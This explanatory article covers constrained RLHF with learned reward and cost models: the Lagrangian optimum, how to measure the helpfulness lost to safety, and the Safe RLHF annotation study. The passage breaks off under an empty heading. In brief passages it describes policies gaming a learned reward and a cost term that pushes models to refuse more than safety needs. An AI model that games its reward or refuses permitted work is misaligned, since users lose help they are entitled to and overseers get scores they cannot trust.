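# Constrained RLHF with learned cost models: what its helpfulness–harmlessness curves show about the price of safety

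## What constrained RLHF is and what its curves are meant to measure

Constrained RLHF trains a language model to be as helpful as it can be while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers below a set limit. In ordinary RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fine-tune a model to score well on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its answers. The constrained version adds a second learned score for harm, called the cost, and applies the limit to it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University introduced the method in *Safe RLHF*. Others have since built on their objective. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, calls it the standard one and reuses the reward and cost models that the Peking group released.

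Papers on constrained RLHF often plot their results with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. Estimating from such a plot how much helpfulness is lost to safety takes some care, because the same point can count as a gain or a loss depending on what it is compared with.

### How RLHF works

Ordinary RLHF usually begins with a language model already fine-tuned on example answers. Developers sample several of the model's responses to each of a set of prompts and ask people which ones they prefer. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. Any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy.

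To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF borrows a statistical model of paired contests, the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $R(x,y)$, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their numbers:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}$$

A gap of zero means people are equally likely to pick either response. A gap of 1 means they pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The reward model is a neural network that computes $R$. Developers typically build it by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train it so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

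The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and reward has no natural zero. The InstructGPT team set zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstration answers averaged zero. A reader can interpret a reward of 3 only by comparing it with other scores from the same reward model.

The last step trains the language model itself, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. An algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimization), samples responses, looks up their rewards, and makes the better ones more likely. Left alone, this process goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a policy that chases its score hard enough ends up with responses that score well without being good. So developers charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from, known as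 the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer training keeps the policy to its starting point, even if moving further would increase reward.

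### Why one preference label mixes two things

Dai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One response gives a complete, well-organized answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, and the second is more harmless. An annotator who can record only one preference has to decide which quality matters more, and the label doesn't include the reason for the choice. A reward model trained on many such labels learns a weighting of helpfulness against harmlessness that nobody chose and nobody can easily look up.

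Such a rate can change even within one project. InstructGPT's labellers prioritised helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same pair of responses could have earned opposite labels at the two stages.

There is also direct evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for each quality at Anthropic. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did "much worse than chance" at predicting preferences about the other, whereas one would expect chance if the two were unrelated. Part of this conflict probably comes from how Anthropic gathered the data, because the harmlessness comparisons came from conversations in which people were trying to provoke bad behaviour,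 where a more compliant answer is usually a worse one. Reward models trained on a mixture of both datasets did learn to favour help in ordinary conversations and polite refusal in harmful ones, and larger models did this better. A single score can therefore work, but it doesn't give the developer a separate control for harm.

Safe RLHF gets that control by asking annotators to rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each response safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model as before. The harmlessness rankings and the labels train a cost model, whose score rises with harm. The labels set the zero point of that score, so a cost above zero means unsafe and a cost below zero means safe. Comparisons alone cannot set a zero point, and without one it would be hard to interpret a limit on cost.

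### The constraint

The formal setting is older than language models. A Markov decision process describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, over and over. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step and a limit $d$ on how much cost the agent may run up on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

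Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and expected total cost over an episode. For a simulated robot, an episode is a long sequence of movements, and the cost might be 1 whenever the robot touches something it should avoid and 0 otherwise. Robotics researchers still state the problem this way, as in *SGPC* (2026).

A single chat response fits the same mould as an episode with one step. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and then the episode ends. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, points out that the response does not determine the next prompt, so nothing carries over from one episode to the next. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem. The totals shrink to single scores, and the objective becomes the one that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026)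 writes out:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] \le d$$

where $C$ is the cost model's score. The software does work token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In Safe RLHF the KL penalty applies at every token, while the reward and the cost arrive only at the last. The one-step picture also breaks down for long conversations, where an early answer shapes what comes later. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes back to the multi-step process partly for that reason. Safe RLHF itself covers only single-turn exchanges.

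The constraint applies to the average cost of a model's responses. Dai and colleagues first state a stricter goal, that every response to every prompt should have a cost of zero or less, but drop it because reinforcement learning methods cannot easily guarantee it. With an average, low-cost responses can offset high-cost ones. A model whose responses cost −1 nine times in ten and +9 the tenth time has a mean cost of zero, so it meets a limit of zero.

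### The 2019 case for separate limits

Instead of setting the limit, a developer could subtract a fixed multiple of cost from reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which they wrote mostly with robots in mind. Their main objection was that an engineer may know how many collisions are tolerable but has no formula for converting that number into a penalty weight before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. They added that a fixed weight doesn't keep the agent safe during training, even if the agent ends up safe. This second objection matters less for a language model, because its training outputs go mostly to the reward and cost models and seldom reach the public.

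Ray and colleagues wanted to keep the task reward (what the agent should do) separate from the constraints (what it shouldn't do). They conjectured that the constraints would carry over better from one task to another, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

They also addressed an obvious objection, that someone has to write the cost function and a badly written one yields an unsafe agent, so constraints only move the difficulty elsewhere. They replied that the techniques for learning reward functions from human data could also learn cost functions. Four years later, Safe RLHF did this for a chatbot. The reply only partly answers the objection, because a learned cost function can also be wrong, and the policy then stays within a limit on the wrong quantity.

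They also wrote that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit $d$ is supposed to be set at that point.

### Reading the plot

Each point on a helpfulness–harmlessness plot represents one trained model. On most such plots, points farther up and to the right are better, but when the horizontal axis shows cost, points farther to the left are better.

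One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both helpfulness and harmlessness and strictly better on one. Nobody with these two goals has a reason to choose a dominated model. The models that no other model dominates make up the Pareto frontier, where improving on one quality means getting worse on the other. A published frontier includes only models that someone has trained, and a better optimiser might push it outward. Some of the helpfulness that seems to be lost to safety may therefore be lost because of imperfect training.

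The robot benchmarks rank agents somewhat differently. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, an agent that exceeds the cost limit ranks below every agent that meets it, however much reward it collects. The same agent could still be on the frontier of a Pareto plot.

The units on the axes matter as well. Some plots use the average scores from the reward and cost models. Others use a win rate, the share of prompts on which a human or AI judge prefers a model's response to that of a fixed opponent. Others again use Elo scores, which come from chess and are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. *ArtifactArena* (2026) gives the conversion: the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

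$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_i - E_j)/400}}$$

so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One unit of reward-model score is worth about 174 Elo points, by Bai and colleagues' reckoning.

A curve's shape can depend on whether it is plotted in win rates or Elo ratings. Gaining 100 Elo points raises a model's win rate from 50% to 64%, but from 91% to only about 95%. A frontier plotted in win rates can therefore flatten near the edge of the plot simply because win rates cannot exceed 100%. Elo has no such ceiling, but it also has no fixed zero, so Dai and colleagues set their starting model to 1000 by hand. Subtracting a rating in one paper from a rating in another is also not meaningful because, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes, ratings fitted to different pools of contestants do not share a scale.

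A judge asked which of two responses is safer will usually pick one even when both are perfectly safe, so a model's harmlessness win rate can keep rising well past the saturation point. The helpfulness the model loses along the way then seems necessary for safety, even though the constraint didn't require it.

### Two baselines for the price of safety

The price of safety is the helpfulness or reward that a developer gives up to meet a cost limit. This loss can be measured against the reference model, which is the model before this round of training, or against the unconstrained optimum, which is the policy that the same training would have produced with the same $\beta$ and no weight on cost. The $\beta$ has to match because a looser KL penalty usually lets the policy reach a higher reward, which changes the baseline.

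Some invented numbers show how much the answers can differ. Reward and cost are averages over a set of test prompts.

| Model | Reward | Cost | Against the reference model | Against the unconstrained optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | +1 | – | loses 5 |
| Unconstrained optimum | 5 | +3 | gains 5 | – |
| Trained with limit 0 | 4 | 0 | gains 4 | loses 1 |
| Trained with limit −2 | 2.5 | −2 | gains 2.5 | loses 2.5 |
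| Badly tuned run | 3 | +0.5 | gains 3 | loses 2 |

The badly tuned run is dominated, since the model with limit 0 is both safer and more helpful. The two constrained models are also safer and more helpful than the reference model, so measured against that first baseline, safety required no loss of helpfulness. Measured against the second baseline, one model lost 1 unit of reward and the other lost 2.5.

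The table also gives the marginal price, which is the reward lost per additional unit of cost reduction, or the slope of the frontier. Moving from the unconstrained optimum to a cost of 0 lowers reward by 1 and cost by 3, or about 0.33 reward per unit of cost. Moving from 0 to −2 lowers reward by 1.5 and cost by 2, or 0.75 per unit. A developer deciding whether to tighten a limit needs the marginal price, which the total price can hide.

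The language-model literature tends to use the first baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Bai and colleagues made a similar comparison when they asked whether alignment training harms capabilities, and their answer for large models was an "almost-categorical no". Their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models matched or beat the untuned originals on most standard tests, while smaller ones got worse. That result covers RLHF as a whole, so it cannot show how much the harmlessness part of the training reduced helpfulness. Measuring that requires a model trained on helpfulness alone, which the same team also built and plotted.

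For the robot benchmarks, Ray and colleagues use the second baseline, dividing each agent's reward by what ordinary PPO earns in the same environment when it ignores costs. They had little choice, because a robot policy starts out random and almost any training improves on it. A language model starts out competent, so comparing the trained model with the starting one is meaningful, but it also makes the results look better than the second baseline would.

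A few researchers use both reference points at once. The simulation in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) constrains helpfulness by requiring the trained policy to close at least 70% of the gap between the reference policy and one that always picks the highest-scoring response available. A policy that just meets this requirement has made most of the available gain over the reference policy but forgone 30% of it.

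Much of the disagreement over how much helpfulness is lost to safety comes from this choice of baseline. The unconstrained optimum is harder to obtain than the starting model because it requires training a second model without the harm constraint. A paper that compares its results only with the starting model doesn't measure how much helpfulness is lost to the constraint.

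## What the mathematics predicts about the curve

Each optimal policy is the reference model with its responses reweighted, and the weights depend only on the reward and cost scores. If training could reach the exact optimum, a developer could therefore calculate the whole helpfulness–harmlessness curve without training a model. This idealised curve includes both baselines and provides a comparison for the published curves.

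### The best policy for a fixed weight on cost

Write $r$ and $c$ for the reward model's and the cost model's scores of a response. Constrained RLHF maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty, subject to $\mathbb{E}[c] \le d$. The standard way to handle the limit is to move it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as a weight on cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r - \lambda c\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) + \lambda d$$

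For any fixed $\lambda$, maximising this Lagrangian is ordinary RLHF with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward. The term $\lambda d$ is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. That policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left((r - \lambda c)/\beta\right)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

Here $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the average of the exponential over the reference model's responses to prompt $x$, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no policy does better, solve the formula for $r - \lambda c$ and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt this gives

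$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r - \lambda c\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) = \beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda\right)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique best policy.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the scores count more. If one response's combined score is 1 point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

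Averaging the best value over prompts and adding back $\lambda d$ gives the dual function, which is the highest value the Lagrangian can reach at each $\lambda$:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\left(\frac{r - \lambda c}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda d$$

Huang, Li and colleagues derived this closed form for constrained RLHF in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024). They wrote the constraint as a required improvement over the reference model's average safety, which is the same constraint with the limit measured from a different starting point.

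Every average in the formula is over the reference model's responses, so a developer can sample and score those once, then compute $g$ for any $\lambda$. Huang and colleagues found that the models they then trained came close to the safety improvements predicted this way. The estimate needs enough samples, though. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) used reference samples to estimate the related trade-off between reward and KL divergence. About a thousand responses per prompt were enough on a safety task and a summarisation task, but ten or a hundred underestimated the achievable reward. The underestimate is worst when the KL penalty is small, because the exponential then puts nearly all the weight on a few high-scoring responses that a small sample may miss.

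### Strong duality and the multiplier as a price

For any policy that meets the limit, $\lambda(d - \mathbb{E}[c])$ is zero or positive, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the policy's objective. The dual function $g(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the Lagrangian, so each $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on what a policy within the limit can achieve. The tightest bound is $g(\lambda^*)$, where $\lambda^*$ minimises $g$. Strong duality means that $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ meets the limit and achieves this bound exactly.

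Strong duality holds here under Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy with an expected cost strictly below the limit. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, argue that this is reasonable in practice, since a model that refuses harmful questions would meet the requirement even if it were less helpful. The condition fails when the limit is at or below the lowest expected cost that any reweighting of the reference model can reach.

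The slope of the dual function is $g'(\lambda) = d - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$. If $\lambda^*$ is positive, the slope there is zero, so the policy's average cost equals the limit $d$. If the unconstrained optimum already meets the limit, $\lambda^*$ is zero and the constraint has no effect.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes $\lambda^*$ as a "shadow price for harmfulness". In economics, the shadow price of a raw material is the extra profit a firm would make from one more unit of it. To see why the term fits, let $V(d)$ be the best objective achievable under limit $d$. By strong duality $V(d)$ is the minimum of $g$, and $d$ appears in $g$ only in the term $\lambda d$. Changing $d$ slightly also shifts the best $\lambda$, but near a minimum a small shift in $\lambda$ has almost no effect on $g$. What remains is

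$$V'(d) = \lambda^*$$

Tightening the limit by 0.1 therefore lowers the best achievable objective by about $0.1\lambda^*$. This makes $\lambda^*$ the marginal price of safety, measured in units of the training objective (reward minus the KL penalty). Published plots usually show the reward alone, so $\lambda^*$ generally isn't the slope of the plotted curve.

Slater's condition also limits how large the multiplier $\lambda^*$ can be. Suppose a developer knows of a policy whose cost is below the limit by an amount $\xi$. Then $\lambda^*$ is at most the loss from switching to that policy, divided by $\xi$. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this standard bound to cap its multiplier. As the limit approaches the lowest reachable cost, $\xi$ shrinks towards zero and the bound stops being useful.

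### The slope of the plotted curve

From the formula for $\pi_\lambda$, a small increase in $\lambda$ changes the log-probability of each response at the rate $-(c - \mathbb{E}[c \mid x])/\beta$. Responses that cost more than the average for their prompt lose probability and cheaper ones gain it. The average of any quantity $f$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{d\lambda} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\lambda}(f, c)\right]$$

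Putting in reward and then cost for $f$ gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\lambda} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)}{\beta}, \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{d\lambda} = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\beta}, \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\,\mathbb{E}[c]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

where the covariance and variance are among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The last ratio is the slope of the plotted curve. It is also the slope of a regression of reward on cost after subtracting each prompt's own averages.

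A variance cannot be negative, so a higher $\lambda$ never raises the expected cost. The covariance can have either sign. It is positive if the more helpful responses to a prompt tend to be more harmful, and lowering cost then lowers reward. If reward and cost are uncorrelated, a small reduction in cost does not lower reward. If the harmful responses are also the less helpful ones, a higher $\lambda$ raises reward, even above that of the unconstrained optimum. This is possible because the KL penalty keeps the unconstrained optimum from reaching the highest possible reward. The extra weight on cost moves the policy further from the reference model in a direction that also raises reward.

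A zero correlation between reward and cost at one value of $\lambda$ may not last, because the policy changes as $\lambda$ rises. Statistical independence is a stronger condition. If reward and cost are independent among the reference model's responses to each prompt, the exponential reweighting keeps them independent as $\lambda$ rises, so the whole curve is flat.

The covariance and variance are computed within each prompt and then averaged, because pooling responses across prompts can mislead. Dangerous prompts may draw responses with high cost and low reward, and harmless prompts the opposite. The pooled responses would then show a negative correlation, as if safety raised helpfulness. But training can change only the responses, and the more helpful response to each dangerous prompt may still be the more harmful one. Prompts whose responses all have the same cost add nothing to the covariance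 or the variance. Adding many of them to a test set leaves the slope at a given $\lambda$ unchanged but shrinks both the average loss of reward and the average reduction in cost. If most of the test set is recipe questions, the average loss will look small even if the loss on the dangerous questions is large.

The rule for $f$ also applies to quantities that the reward and cost models only approximate. If $f$ is the harm that people would actually find in a response, raising $\lambda$ reduces that harm only while it covaries positively with the cost model's score. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same covariance identity to show how a learned score can keep improving while the true value levels off or falls.

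### A worked example

Take a single prompt to which the reference model gives three responses with equal probability, and set $\beta = 1$. A full answer with dangerous details has reward 2 and cost 2. A flat refusal has reward −1 and cost −2. A safe partial answer has reward 1 and cost −1. The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ then gives these policies:

| Policy | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer | Reward | Cost | KL divergence | Slope |
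|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | – |
| λ = 0 | 71% | 4% | 26% | 1.64 | 1.08 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| λ = 0.447 | 37% | 11% | 52% | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| λ = 0.7 | 21% | 17% | 62% | 0.87 | −0.55 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| λ = 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 0.60 | −0.97 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The model trained with $\lambda = 0.7$ beats the reference model on both axes, but its reward is 0.77 below the unconstrained optimum's, a loss of about half. Reward has no natural zero, so measuring from the reference model is more informative. Unconstrained training would have raised reward by 0.97 over the reference model, and the weight on cost reduced that gain by about four-fifths.

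The slope rises from 0.42 to 0.73 because fewer full answers are left to replace with partial ones. Each of these replacements loses 1 point of reward and removes 3 points of cost. Once few full answers are left, reducing cost further means replacing partial answers with refusals, which loses 2 points of reward for each point of cost removed. The slope approaches 2 as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

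Refusals become more common even though the cost model already scores the partial answer as safe. The term $-\lambda c$ rewards lowering the cost from −1 to −2 as much as lowering it from 1 to 0, so the policy keeps giving up helpfulness for a larger safety margin.

The slope of the plot also differs from $\lambda$ in this example. At $\lambda = 0$ the slope is already 0.42. Moving slightly away from the unconstrained optimum lowers reward, but it also brings the policy closer to the reference model, and to a first approximation the smaller KL penalty offsets the lost reward. At $\lambda = 1$ the KL divergence is growing again, so $\lambda$ is greater than the slope. The final $\lambda$ in a training log could therefore understate or overstate the helpfulness lost per unit of safety.

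### Fixed weights trace the same curve

Developers can run constrained RLHF with a multiplier that adjusts until the cost meets the limit, or with a weight fixed in advance. With exact optimisation, the two approaches produce the same set of models.

Training with a fixed weight $\lambda$ gives $\pi_\lambda$, the policy that scores highest on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost minus the KL penalty. If its average cost is $k$, no other policy can have a cost of $k$ or less and a higher objective, because that policy would score higher than $\pi_\lambda$. So every fixed weight solves the constrained problem with the limit set to the resulting policy's average cost. Strong duality gives the converse, that for every limit that satisfies Slater's condition, some fixed weight solves the problem. In the example, an adaptive method with a limit of 0 should settle at $\lambda = 0.447$, and fixing the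 weight at 0.447 from the start would produce the same model.

The adaptive method does not move the frontier, but it does save work. A developer who knows the limit but not the weight would otherwise have to train several models to find the weight, which was the objection Ray and colleagues raised to fixed penalties in 2019. Huang and colleagues get the same saving by first finding $\lambda^*$, which they do by minimising the dual function on stored reference samples, and then training the model once with that weight fixed.

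If an experiment shows adaptive training ahead of a full sweep of fixed weights, the cause must therefore be imperfect optimisation or unequal settings. One setting that can change unnoticed is $\beta$. Rescaling the combined reward $r - \lambda c$ as $\lambda$ moves also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty, which puts the run on a different curve. The adaptive run may also have trained for longer. Du and colleagues tested fixed weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an adaptive weight that did considerably better than the fixed weight of 2. But the adaptive run started from the finished model with weight 2, trained for up to another hour, and used a separate cost model that the fixed runs did not, so its advantage can't be credited to adaptation alone.

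The equivalence depends on the KL penalty. Without one, the best policy for a given weight picks the response with the highest $r - \lambda c$. In the example, that is the full answer for $\lambda$ below 1/3, the partial answer between 1/3 and 2, and the refusal above 2. The curve reduces to three points, none with a cost of zero. The best policy under a cost limit of zero would give the full answer a third of the time and the partial answer otherwise. Those two responses tie at $\lambda = 1/3$, so the weight alone doesn't determine the mixture.

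A neural network may be unable to represent $\pi_\lambda$ exactly. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which applies constrained training to models that write database queries, shows that the gap between the constrained problem and its dual then depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate arbitrary policies. The gap is zero if the network can match them all, even though the optimisation over its parameters is not convex. Otherwise, the frontier may have dents that no fixed weighting of reward and cost reaches. Training with an adaptive multiplier also maximises a weighted sum once the multiplier settles, so it would miss the same dents.

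### Why simultaneous updates can oscillate

Adaptive methods usually change $\lambda$ before the policy reaches its optimum. Safe RLHF, for instance, alternates between small updates to the policy and small updates to the multiplier. $\lambda$ rises as long as the cost is above the limit. By the time the cost has come down to the limit, $\lambda$ is too high, so the cost keeps falling and the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be. Then $\lambda$ starts to fall, and the policy overshoots in the other direction.

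*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple game. In its smallest version, one player chooses $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to lower it, so the balance point is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ simultaneously, the pair $(x, y)$ spirals away from the balance point, and each step multiplies its distance by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one full turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by about 37%.

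The KL penalty damps this motion by pulling the policy back towards the reference model, but not always enough. Li and colleagues built a problem with two responses in which the limit allows the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. The reference model already uses that response 30% of the time and is therefore the optimum, with $\lambda^* = 1$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates kept oscillating. Linearising simultaneous updates near the optimum shows that they spiral inwards if the step size for $\lambda$ is less than $\beta$ divided by the variance of the cost. In this problem that threshold is 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24, so the updates would have settled with a step size for $\lambda$ below it.

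Their remedy, the optimistic primal-dual method, updates the multiplier using a forecast of the next gradient. In the version they ran on a language model, the forecast is twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the cost was 0.6 above the limit at the previous step and is 0.4 above it now, the update uses an excess of 0.2, so $\lambda$ rises more slowly before the policy reaches the limit. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, with step sizes deliberately set large enough to destabilise ordinary updates. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. This shows that the optimistic method tolerates large steps, but not that ordinary updates fail at the smaller steps a careful developer would choose.

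### What the convergence theorems cover

Many guarantees for these methods apply to an average over training. Du and colleagues prove one for a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Averaged over $K$ rounds, the shortfall in the objective and the excess cost are each at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{K}$, plus errors from limited preference data and from estimating the policy's cost. Reducing the $1/\sqrt{K}$ term tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reaches the same rate for multi-step conversations, with additional errors from having finitely many human raters and from cutting conversations short. Its only experiment is a simulated problem with 10 states and 4 actions.

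Du and colleagues' guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all $K$ rounds, but a developer releases one model, usually the last. In the three-response example, a run that spent 47% of its rounds at the $\lambda = 0$ policy and the rest at the $\lambda = 1$ policy would have an average cost of zero, but nearly half of its checkpoints would have a cost of 1.08. Its average reward would be 1.09, compared with 1.15 for the single policy that meets the limit, so oscillating would also reduce helpfulness. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, make the same objection to averaged guarantees and add that storing every intermediate policy takes a lot of memory.

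The theorem also treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every possible response to every prompt. Its error bound grows with the number of entries, and a real language model would need so many that the bound is too large to be useful. Du and colleagues leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

Newer results do cover the last policy. Li and colleagues prove that, for exact distributions over responses, the optimistic method's distance from the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. They assume Slater's condition, bounded scores, and a reference model that gives every allowed response at least some minimum probability. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. Its size depends on the errors in each policy update and on that minimum probability, which is tiny for responses hundreds of tokens long.

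Lu and colleagues study the general multi-step problem with an entropy bonus, which, like the KL penalty, makes the best policy for each $\lambda$ unique and the dual function smooth. They count how many policy-gradient evaluations it takes to bring the last policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. Their simplest method, which updates the policy once per multiplier update, needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{5}$, so halving the error takes 32 times as many evaluations. If training starts from a good policy, found by solving the first policy problem to high accuracy, the same method needs $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, and halving the error takes about 11 times as many. A version that nearly solves the policy problem before each multiplier update needs $1/\epsilon^2$, or 4 times as many. Earlier guarantees were often weaker, with exponents as high as 10, or assumed that every policy can visit every state.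 The new proofs avoid that assumption but apply to tabular policies and policies linear in a fixed set of features.

For more general policies, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* proves convergence to a stationary point, where no small change to the policy helps but a better policy may exist elsewhere. Its simpler algorithm alternates gradient steps on the policy and on a variable that plays the multiplier's role, and the proof assumes that the objective is strongly concave in that variable. The Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so it meets that assumption only if a developer adds a penalty on $\lambda$, which shifts the solution slightly away from the original limit. A second algorithm doesn't need this assumption because it penalises moves away from chosen anchor points, and it is guaranteed to reach an approximate stationary point.

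## The Safe RLHF experiment and its published curve

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 52,000 examples of following instructions. They chose it partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, so annotators have something to compare. They ran their pipeline three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they sampled answers from the latest model, had people label them, trained a new reward model and a new cost model, and fine-tuned the language model against both. The plot that compares Safe RLHF with training that uses fixed weights on cost comes from a separate experiment.

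### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Annotators first checked each prompt and answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They judged the answer together with its prompt, so a good answer to a dangerous question could be safe. They then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

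*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Peking group developed the two-stage annotation scheme for a companion dataset. The researchers initially asked annotators to do everything in one pass, but the two groups disagreed about questions such as whether a factually wrong answer is harmful. The researchers rejected every batch of labels for the first two weeks. Agreement in their quality checks then rose from 60–70% to around 90% over two months, and they gave much of the credit to splitting the task into two stages.

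The annotation instructions define helpfulness without regard to law or morality, so if a user asks for a crime plan, the more detailed and workable plan is the more helpful answer. For harmlessness, annotators had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, but among safe answers they were to prefer one that gives advice, facts or legal guidance over a flat refusal. Users will often find such an answer more helpful too, so the two rankings partly agree among safe answers. This should make the trade-off between safety and helpfulness look smaller than it would if a flat refusal always ranked as the most harmless answer.

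Dai and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers approved less than 80% of the work they checked with the single label, compared with at least 90% with separate labels. The benefit of separate labels may be smaller on other data. In the larger BeaverTails release, which has about 334,000 safety labels for roughly 100,000 distinct answers, agreement was 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, close to the single-label figure from Dai and colleagues. The BeaverTails annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe.

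Ji and colleagues also found that their reward model's scores were not significantly correlated with the safe label. This is weak evidence that a developer can remove some harm with little loss of helpfulness. They pooled answers to many prompts, whereas the slope of the ideal curve depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. Because reward scores for different prompts have no common zero, pooling adds noise that can hide a real correlation. The answers also came from Alpaca-7B, and the correlation may change as training changes the policy. They state the result in a figure caption without a coefficient.

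### A cost model with a meaningful zero

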